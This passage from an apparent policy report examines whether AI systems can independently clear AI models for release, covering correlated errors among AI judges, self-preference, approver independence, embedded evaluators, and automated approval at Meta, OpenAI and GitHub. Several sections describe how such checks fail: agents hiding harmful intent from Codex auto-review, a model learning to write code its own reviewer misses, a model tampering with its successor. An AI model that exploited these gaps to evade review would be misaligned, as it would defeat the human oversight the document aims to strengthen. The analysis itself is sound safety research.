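The officer also needs the raw evidence. If the approving system chooses the passages she reads, she is checking an argument against material selected to support it, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did badly when the sources seemed to fit. A fuller explanation from the system is no substitute for that evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that they can increase over-reliance unless the answer is easy to verify. She could read the full results of a few randomly chosen tests, including transcripts the system did not mention. But access does not ensure that she will look, since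 Skitka's students did not always use the perfectly accurate gauges in front of them.

A stronger measure is to make the officer reach a judgement before she sees the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends it. But it is not enough if she can then quietly change her mind. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians recorded their own answers first, and many still gave up a correct one when a source seemed to support the AI's answer. A developer could hold any release that the officer initially rejected until a second person has examined the disagreement. This would cause more false alarms, but it would preserve objections that she might otherwise drop after seeing the recommendation.

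The officer must also be able to refuse without being penalised. The evidence for this comes from cases such as Cigna's scorecards and the Boeing delegates who worried about what would happen if they reported pressure, not from experiments. A developer could have someone outside the product organisation set the officer's pay, and could avoid tracking how fast she signs. Most of her refusals would be mistaken, because so few of the models that reach her are unsafe. If she wrongly held back 2% of the 980 safe models and caught one of the 2 unsafe ones, about 20 of her 21 refusals would be wrong, and a manager who judged her by that record would lead her to stop refusing.

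The 50% figure is a target, since nobody has tested these measures together on the clearance of AI models. A developer could measure how close its officers come by slipping 20 test records with serious planted faults into the queue over two years, each with a confident recommendation to release. A pass mark of five faults found would distinguish an officer who catches 50% of such faults from one who catches 5%, with less than a 1% chance of misjudging either. The planted faults would have to resemble those that the approving system misses, which is difficult to arrange. Even a rough test would keep officers alert, since the next file might be a plant. Green wants public agencies to show that their form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and this test would be one way for a developer to meet that standard.

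### Preparing to answer for it

A defender of the signature can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. An officer who knows she may lose her job over a bad release will ask for more tests, start earlier and turn away a weak safety case before it reaches the approving system. A count of the machine's mistakes that she caught does not measure these effects.

This effect could be larger than the one in the worked example. If the developer's teams submitted 15 unsafe models instead of 20 because they expected her to scrutinize them, and the system still missed one in ten, false clearances would fall from 2 to 1.5. That reduction of 0.5 is five times what the careless officer achieves by reading files.

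Experiments give some support to the idea that accountability makes people check automated systems more carefully. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots in simulated flights checked their automated aids more often and made fewer errors if they felt accountable for how they used them. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect on their performance. Conscientious pilots may tend both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, without one causing the other. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more favourable result. Its 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters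 held them accountable.

Company audits come closer to a real sign-off, because several countries have required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report or be named. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* describes the earlier findings as mixed. Carcello and Li found that audits improved after Britain began requiring a signature, as measured by a drop in the unusual accounting adjustments that can disguise poor results. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (2014) detected no substantial change, and its statistical tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter economically.

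Research on the American rule, which requires firms to disclose the partner's name but doesn't require a signature, is just as divided. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose significantly in the first year. Another study found no significant improvement in eight of nine measures of quality, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2019). One explanation its researchers offered was that partners already had enough to lose. The same may be true of a safety officer at a well-known AI company.

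The audit studies probably overstate how well a signature works as a check on an AI recommendation. An audit partner directs the work she signs for, so she can change it if she becomes more careful, but an officer who first sees the case just before launch cannot. Cigna's denial letters carried the names of individual doctors, but this did not lead the doctors to open the files.

The officer therefore has to be accountable from early on and help decide which tests to run. Under full automation, a chair who answered for the whole arrangement might have some of the same influence, since she could also demand better tests. But she would be answering for hundreds of models, so product teams would have less reason to expect her to ask about theirs.

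## Whether an AI approver can be independent of the system it clears

If safety officers catch few of an approving system's mistakes, a developer might have a second AI system check the first. That helps only if the second system catches faults the first one misses. The approving system is meant to catch what the candidate system's builders missed, so it should not share their blind spots or their incentive to launch. A rival company's model, for example, has no stake in the launch, but it may have learned from much the same text as the candidate and have the same gaps.

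### How much a second system adds

Suppose a developer deploys a candidate only if two approving systems both clear it, and each wrongly clears an unsafe candidate with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors: 0 if one system's mistake tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. The covariance of the two errors is the chance that both systems fail, minus the *p*² we would expect if they were independent. It also equals *r* times *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of each error. The chance that both fail is therefore

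*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 5%, both systems fail 0.25% of the time when *r* is 0 and about 2.6% of the time when *r* is 0.5. The developer in the earlier example considers five unsafe candidates a year, so with one approving system it would falsely clear one every four years on average. Adding a second system would lengthen that interval to 80 years if the two were fully independent, but to less than eight years if their failures had a correlation of 0.5.

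*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for how often two systems with different error rates fail together. If one errs 10% of the time and the other 5%, they fail together 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when the first system also fails wherever the second does. The joint failure rate can therefore differ tenfold between pairs of systems with the same individual error rates.

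### What researchers have measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

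Larger panels help less than their size suggests. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.39. A panel of *n* judges with correlation *r* is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges, which in this case is 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, the figure could never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

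A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which model was right.

A developer could try using an approving system from a different family of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true, reading the judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With a second way of reading the judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.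 The formula helps explain why the gain is small. With *p* at 5%, that drop in correlation cuts joint failures from about 2.0% to 1.5%, whereas halving both systems' error rates instead would cut them to 0.9%. An approving system's accuracy therefore probably matters more than whether it comes from a different family.

Selecting models more carefully works a little better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce their answers by measuring how well their text compresses together. Groups of five models chosen for difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups, which is useful but far from independence. Using a different type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that such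 judges' errors correlated with those of ordinary language models.

Progress in AI may make the second check less valuable. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as did Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If each system misses a share *p* of unsafe candidates and their misses have correlation *r*, the second system catches (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of the first one's misses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better models lower *p* from 5% to 1% but raise *r* from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of unsafe candidates that both systems miss falls from 1.7% to 0.6%, so the public is safer. But the second system now catches only 40% of the first one's misses, down from 67%, and a developer that still relied on it as a fully independent check would be overconfident.

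All these studies used exam questions, factual claims or similar tasks, and none measured how often two systems clear the same unsafe model. A developer could estimate that by giving both systems the same test records with planted faults and counting the faults that both miss. It should have its human officers review the same records for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than human responses did. If the same is true of judgments about safety evidence, a person who is somewhat less accurate than a second AI system might still catch more of what the first system misses.

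### Favouring a relative

An approving system might also be too lenient toward a candidate that resembles it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained the difference. Removing the developer's name from a test record would therefore not be enough to prevent this bias.

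Other results are more mixed. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges and almost none in the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5. An earlier study it cites found that the same model strongly favoured its own programming answers but showed the reverse on medical ones. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards models from their own families. Some apparent favouritism may also be deserved. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that a judge can prefer its own family's answers because they are better.

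Goel and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing the scores that nine judges gave to 39 models with the models' actual accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same material in multiple-choice form. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

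This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that grades from its own knowledge will accept any wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found the same mechanism when judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. If a candidate gives dangerous advice about storing two household chemicals together, and the approving system has the same mistaken belief, the approving system could read the whole conversation impartially and find nothing wrong.

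An AI judge's bias towards related models seems to fade quickly as the relationship becomes more distant. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges grading models that had been trained on text written by another model. The judge's bias towards the trained model averaged 23.6% when the judge had written the text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when the writer came from the same family but a different series. Using a less closely related approver should therefore reduce favouritism much more than it reduces shared errors.

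Copies of one model can also act together instead of checking one another. Tieman and Markou note, for example, that few of the hundreds of agents involved in the Hugging Face attack refused.

### When author and reviewer are the same model

OpenAI already uses one model both to write code and to check proposed changes for faults before they enter the company's software. The writer and the reviewer, both part of its Codex tool, are "the same underlying model with different tasks", according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

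The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors alter the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar and conclude that sharing a model has not meaningfully weakened the check so far. They have also seen fewer changes that later needed bug fixes, which suggests that the reviewer catches real faults.

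The 46% and 53% figures are weak evidence about shared blind spots, though. They measure how often people act on the reviewer's comments, and the reviewer can't comment on a fault that both it and the code's author miss. A separate experiment tested this more directly by counting how many faults the reviewer found among those people had already confirmed. The reviewer found more in human-written code than in Codex's code, and the gap widened when it had less computing time. This could be because the reviewer shares Codex's blind spots or because Codex's faults are harder to find.

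Comparing the reviewer with another company's model on the same Codex-written code would help tell these explanations apart. If both missed the same faults, those faults would probably be hard to detect, or ones that most models miss. If the other company's model caught many that Codex missed, OpenAI would have evidence against using one model to both write and review code.

Deliberate evasion is harder to test for. In a talk on the same work, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) warned that a model could learn to write code that its own reviewer doesn't catch. She and her colleagues write that there is no clean, direct way to measure this. A developer that let a model approve its own successor would have the same difficulty, with much more at stake.

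### Who controls the approving system

Whoever trains, instructs, pays for or can replace an approving system has some influence over what it clears.

| Arrangement | Who trains it | Who instructs it | Who pays | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer uses its own model | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| The developer licenses a rival's model | The rival | The developer | The developer | The developer |
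| An outside evaluator runs a rival's model | The rival | The evaluator | The developer or donors | The evaluator, whom the developer may be able to dismiss |
| A public agency runs a model | Probably an AI company | The agency | Taxpayers | The agency |

Licensing a rival's model to act as the approver changes only who trains it. The developer could still write lenient instructions, or switch suppliers after a refusal. Even a public agency would probably depend on an AI company for the model, because few other organisations can train one good enough.

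Financial auditors have faced a similar conflict for much longer, since the companies whose accounts they check also pay them. Auditors of listed American companies may not own shares in a client or accept a fee that depends on what they find. After Enron collapsed, whose auditor had also sold it consulting services, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act forbids auditors to keep the books of companies they audit, requires the lead partner to be replaced after five years, and gives a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, the power to hire and pay the auditor. A separate board inspects the audit firms.

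Several of these rules have close equivalents for an approving system. The ban on auditing one's own books would exclude any model that had helped to build the candidate. This condition would be hard to meet because, as Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. The ban on contingent fees would prohibit a developer from rewarding the approving system during training for verdicts that suit the launch schedule. A committee of the board, not the product managers, should control the approving system's instructions and decide when to replace it.

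Rotating audit partners carries over less well to AI approvers, because a new partner brings a fresh perspective but a new model may have the same blind spots as the old one. The audit rules also leave the client paying the auditor, so they limit the conflict of interest without removing it.

Evaluators of AI companies have proposed similar rules for themselves. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment that depends on the findings. A developer's own approving system would fail the first condition, however accurate it was. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' current safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision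 authority.

### Who clears the approver

An approving system is itself an AI system, so someone has to clear it. If people clear the first one and each generation then clears the next, the risk accumulates. Suppose each clears its successor correctly with probability 0.98. If the clearances are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82.

After 34 generations the chance is about even.

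Assuming that errors are independent could overstate or understate the risk. If each clearance has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance of ten correct clearances in a row is about 82%. If every generation had the same blind spot, errors would cluster and that chance could be as high as 98%, but in the remaining 2% of cases every clearance would be wrong and no later system would notice. Errors might also compound, because an approving system that should have failed is probably a worse judge of its successor.

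Putting a better judge at the top doesn't solve this. *Pramana* (2026) points out that measuring an AI judge's accuracy requires correct answers, and if a stronger judge supplies them, someone has to check that judge too.

Human approvers face the same regress. Directors appoint the officer who signs, shareholders elect the directors, and none of them has been shown to be a perfect judge. We tolerate this because courts, rivals, journalists and accidents expose some of their mistakes without relying on their judgement. An AI approver needs similar checks, with results that do not come from the chain of systems under test.

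Planted faults are one such check, since whoever planted a fault knows it is there. Another is to look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a tester can see this without knowing which number is larger. Similarly, a tester could separately ask an approving system whether the candidate's safeguards stopped every attack and whether at least one attack got through.

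This check catches only contradictions, so it can't distinguish a system that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one from a system that is right. In the experiments with the models' written answers, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes.

Even an imperfect outside check makes a large difference. If it catches three in four wrong clearances before the new approving system starts work, the chance of error at each step falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the chance of ten correct clearances rises to about 0.95. The gain shrinks if the outsiders rely on a related model, because they will then miss many of the same faults.

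### A rival or a public agency

Elon Musk has suggested that developers test each other's models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies".

A rival company gains when a developer's launch is delayed, so it has a reason to look hard for faults in the developer's model. But if a few companies examined one another's models every few months, they might learn to be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment in return. The examining company would also see unreleased products. A neutral organisation could reduce both problems by running the rival's model itself and keeping the results from the rival. Neither arrangement would remove the errors that models from different companies share.

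A public agency could have the legal power to refuse a deployment, which no rival of the developer has. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot compel developers to submit them, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. An agency also needs enough experts to reach its own view, which the aviation regulator lacked when it oversaw Boeing. Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI systems and want their national companies to lead. An agency that published its reasons and answered to courts would still be more independent of the developer than any approver the developer could set up.

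### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators are to verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process and finished models. He cites banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was working with independent evaluators, starting with a team from METR, which will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

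Access during development matters because a test just before release comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. A badly behaved model might also do damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work itself, but the argument is sound, and it also applies to an approving system that is given only the final test record.

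Evaluators inside the company could also examine the approving system in ways that an outsider who reads only published reports cannot. They could find out whether the same team trained the candidate and its approver, plant faults without warning, and count how often someone re-ran the approver after a refusal.

Companies differ in how much access they give assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

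The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still have strong views about what the company should do. The AI Evaluator Forum's answer is to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and let them say publicly where they disagree. That seems better than looking for an evaluator with no views.

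A larger weakness is that embedded evaluators only advise. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix the faults testers find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could go further and promise not to use an approving system that its embedded evaluators had rejected, which would give them a veto over the approving system but not over each release.

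### The proposed standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning an organisation that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the organisation is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

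*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) describes a plan modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. If it worked, no developer could choose a lenient auditor or write its own test for an approving system. But FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the AI companies now plan to go ahead without government oversight. They had first wanted federal involvement, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against.

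Without such oversight, the body has its own regress problem, because it would certify the auditors who check the companies that founded it. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that its enforcement powers were still undefined in September, and that its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The same article lists METR's founder among possible scientific advisers, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. That appointment would have an evaluator's chief executive advising the body that accredits evaluators.

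Some people in the industry also fear that the standards could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models, who might have little say in writing them. Independent directors, public funding and the power to suspend members would partly address this concern. But if the largest members could leave whenever the body refused them, it would be no more independent than an AI approver that its owner can replace.

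### Showing which system was tested

Even an excellent evaluation is of little use to the public if the developer then deploys a different system. This can happen innocently, when engineers adjust a model after the last test, or on purpose. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how the access companies have promised can produce useful results, and part of the answer is a record that links each result to a particular system.

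The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same one is practically impossible. A developer could use it as follows:

1. Before testing, the evaluator computes fingerprints of the candidate's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its standing instructions and its safeguards.
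2. The evaluator signs a record that contains these fingerprints, the test results and the exact version of the approving system, and deposits it with an outside body.
3. After release, someone with access to the developer's machines computes the fingerprints again and compares them.

Outsiders cannot do the last step, the comparison, alone because they don't have a closed model's weights. An embedded evaluator could do it for them, or special hardware could report what it is running. The comparison also needs repeating because developers often update their models and safeguards.

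The record should number every run of the approving system and include the refusals. If a developer ran the system five times and kept only the one approval, a reviewer could then see four refusals or four missing numbers. This works only if the developer cannot run the system without recording it, which is a reason for an outside body to control the system.

A fingerprint shows that the developer deployed the model that the evaluator tested, but not that the tests were good or that the approving system understood the results. A fault that every model misses will get through approval even if the records are correct.

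## What automated approval of code and agent actions has shown

No leading developer lets an AI system approve its models for deployment, so most of the figures for approving systems in the preceding sections are invented. Real figures exist for two more modest kinds of approval. Meta lets software approve changes to its code, and up to 25,000 changes go through the system in a day. OpenAI lets one AI agent approve risky steps that another agent proposes.

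### How Meta's RADAR works

Meta automated part of its code review because its engineers could no longer keep up with reviews. In one year, the amount of code in each change roughly doubled and the number of changes per engineer rose by 51%, mostly because AI agents were helping to write them. The share of changes that a colleague reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's answer, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). It is a funnel that approves the least risky changes and sends the rest to people. A typical AI-written change passes through five stages:

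1. RADAR checks whether the change is eligible. Many AI-written changes come from standing jobs, such as removing unused code. A job qualifies only if, over the past 60 days, it caused no production incident (a failure in a live service), people seldom rejected or reversed its changes, and it produced enough of them to judge.

2. A machine-learning model ranks the change by how likely it is to cause an incident. The change must normally fall among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the job has a strong record. For changes that engineers write themselves, the default is the safest 5%.

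3. A language model reads the code. It approves only if every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as added tests or tidier formatting, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single warning sign, such as a logic error or a security hole, sends the change to a person.

4. Conventional software, which always gives the same answer to the same input, runs the last validation checks.

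5. The approved change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. If nobody does, it joins the codebase, or "lands".

This is the fourth step on the ladder of automation, where AI decides and a person may veto. When an engineer writes the change, though, the engineer chooses whether to ship it once approved or wait for a colleague. RADAR can let such a change land with a human review afterwards or, under stricter criteria, with no human review.

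Some changes skip the AI reviewer. If a program follows fixed rules to make the same edit everywhere, Meta can vet the program once and let all its edits through. A board that installs an AI system to approve deployments also decides once for many later cases, but unlike Meta, it doesn't know in advance what the system will do each time.

RADAR is not allowed to approve changes to code under Meta's financial-reporting controls, however low the risk. Even a spelling correction there would need a person's approval. Adams and colleagues write only that such areas require human judgement, but a language model can surely judge a spelling correction. The more likely reason is that American law holds particular people responsible for a company's accounts.

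Meta also bars automated jobs whose names contain certain words, such as "test", so that they cannot alter its testing systems without human oversight. An AI developer could similarly let only people approve changes to the evaluations its approving system relies on.

### A fiftieth of the incidents

RADAR reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers later undid the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate for other changes.

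The comparison is skewed because RADAR takes the safest changes and leaves the hard ones to people. The ranking model alone could produce much of the difference. Adams and colleagues give an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at six times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times the average. This thirteenfold difference would exist before anyone decided who should review the changes, and RADAR draws mostly on the safer end of the safer group.

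A smaller problem is that the rates cover every change RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. Some of these may never have gone into use, and so could not have caused an incident. Even if none of them went into use, this would explain only a 1.6-fold difference.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Meta could randomly send one in ten of the changes that RADAR is about to approve to a human reviewer instead, then compare the incidents in the two groups. The paper includes no such comparison, but according to a footnote, experts examined the incidents among RADAR's changes and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If they were right, human review of RADAR's changes would have taken time without preventing any of these incidents.

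Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report that safety remained stable. Comparing RADAR's results under the two thresholds would be better evidence, but they publish only combined rates for the whole period, so readers cannot compare the months before and after the threshold was relaxed.

The results still support the claim that a company with good records can identify hundreds of thousands of decisions on which a human reviewer would probably add little. They don't show that RADAR would do well on the decisions it passes to people, which would include whether to approve a new flagship model for deployment.

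### A reviewer for agents' actions

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It must ask permission for anything else, such as connecting to the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking a person each time worked badly, because some users approved commands they did not understand and others switched off the restrictions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had given standing permission for every command that began with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might want to do, including harmful actions.

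Auto-review sends these requests to a second Codex agent, whose only job is to approve or refuse them under a written policy. The reviewer reads the conversation, the results of earlier steps and the exact request, but not the first agent's private reasoning. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the first agent's permissions stay the same.

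If the reviewer refuses, the first agent must find a safer way or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, halt the work. A user who disagrees can authorise one more attempt at the same action, but the reviewer also reviews that attempt and can refuse again if the policy does not allow user overrides. A cautious developer would want the same asymmetry for model releases, where overruling a block should be harder than adding one.

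Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, which needed no review. Under manual approval, it would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

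Auto-review approved 99.1% of a larger sample of real requests. This measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Safety depends on how many dangerous requests the reviewer stops. Real dangerous requests are too rare to measure this well, so OpenAI wrote artificial cases. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the cases where an overeager agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible.

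If all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct and the reviewer catches real cases as often as artificial ones, there would have been about 7.75 dangerous requests. The reviewer would have missed 0.75, which is about 10% of the dangerous requests and three in every 40,000 actions. Many companies would accept that for a coding assistant. But a developer that considers five unsafe models a year, as in the earlier example, and misses 10% of them would release one about every two years.

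Trębacz and colleagues write that "Auto-review should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and that it is not a defence against scheming. It reviews only the actions for which an agent requests approval, and an agent that hides its intentions can make a harmful request look innocent. Auto-review is still useful for its purpose because most coding agents are probably not scheming. This limitation would matter more in a system that approves new models, because whether a candidate is hiding its intentions is one of the main things its developer needs to know before deploying it.

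### From comments to approvals

In the second half of 2026, automated approval spread from the largest companies' internal tools to products that anyone can buy. On the code-hosting site GitHub, programmers propose changes in "pull requests", and a project can require a certain number of approvals before a change merges. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, has been able to give one of these approvals since 1 September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and Copilot's approval lapses if the author adds to the change afterwards.

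Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a course for developers, warns that requiring a set number of approvals does not keep duties separate, because a bot's approval can count. A rule that once required a second person may therefore no longer do so, even if its wording hasn't changed. The course recommends giving every part of the code a human owner whose approval is compulsory, and keeping the owners' login details away from agents. An AI developer's release policy could have the same gap if it asks for "two approvals" and was written when only people could approve. Such a policy should now specify that the approvals must come from people.

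Anthropic began selling a more ambitious tool in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes one agent that reviews a pull request, another that repairs it, and a third that decides whether it can be merged. The approval agent follows a policy that each team writes and keeps in a file with its code. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes alone and reserve others for people. A team would be wise to reserve changes to the policy file itself. Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs and security flaws, and where Claude also wrote the code, it may overlook the same mistakes when reviewing it.

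In the same month, PyTorch, an open-source library that many developers use to build AI models, adopted GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes it as an open-source take on RADAR that can approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers. RADAR excludes open-source code, so within about six months the method had spread to a kind of code that Meta's original rules left to human reviewers. There may be good reasons for this, and limiting GreenLight to maintainers is a safeguard, but the scope of a delegation tends to grow in this way.

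OpenAI now sends every engineer's pull request through an AI security review that can block a merge without a human decision, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has used an AI system on tens of thousands of changes that approves clean code and blocks code with serious faults. OpenAI's code-review models are "superhuman" on the company's benchmarks, but its safety researchers worry about how people use them. In their earlier work on code review, Trębacz and colleagues called over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

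Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, points out that Copilot can't be fired and isn't accountable for a failure as a human reviewer would be. For code, companies have a fairly good reply, which is that the author is accountable. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes an Anthropic team whose principles include "You land it, you own it". The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

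That reply applies poorly to a model release. A model's nearest equivalent to an author is the team that trained it, the people a developer would least want as the only humans involved in approving it. A programmer can also fairly take responsibility for a small change because they can understand it completely, but nobody on a team of hundreds understands a frontier model that well.

### Thirty clean releases

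RADAR's volume gives Meta a long record of similar decisions, which no model developer has. At its peak rate of 25,000 reviews a day, with about 60% approved, RADAR completes 3,000 approvals in under five hours. A developer that clears 50 models a year would take 60 years to reach the same number.

If *n* clearances produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 30 clean model releases, which would take this developer more than seven months, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. If one of the 30 had failed, the bound would be about 15%.

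A clean record of 30 releases is even weaker evidence about the approving system than this suggests, because it also depends on how many of the candidates are unsafe. If only 2% of a developer's models are unsafe, a system that approved every model without reading anything would still have about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of getting through 30 releases without a failure. The board could therefore see the same clean record from an excellent judge as from a system that approves everything.

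The rule of three also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. This is reasonable for RADAR's standing jobs, some of which may land up to 2,000 similar changes a day. But successive models differ in ways that matter to safety, which is why each one is tested, so thirty clean releases may be only weak evidence that the next model is safe.

The shortage of cases would affect the other stages of the funnel too. Meta could train its ranking model on past incidents, but a developer that has had two or three bad releases has almost nothing to train one on. The 60-day record that RADAR requires of each automated job would cover about eight models, which is probably too few to establish a low failure rate.

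Small updates are a better case because a developer may make hundreds of them a year, and they resemble one another more than new models do. With 600 clean updates, the bound falls to 0.5%. That might be low enough if the worst plausible outcome were a ruder chatbot, but it would be far too high for an update that could weaken the safeguards against biological weapons.

### When a mistake can be undone

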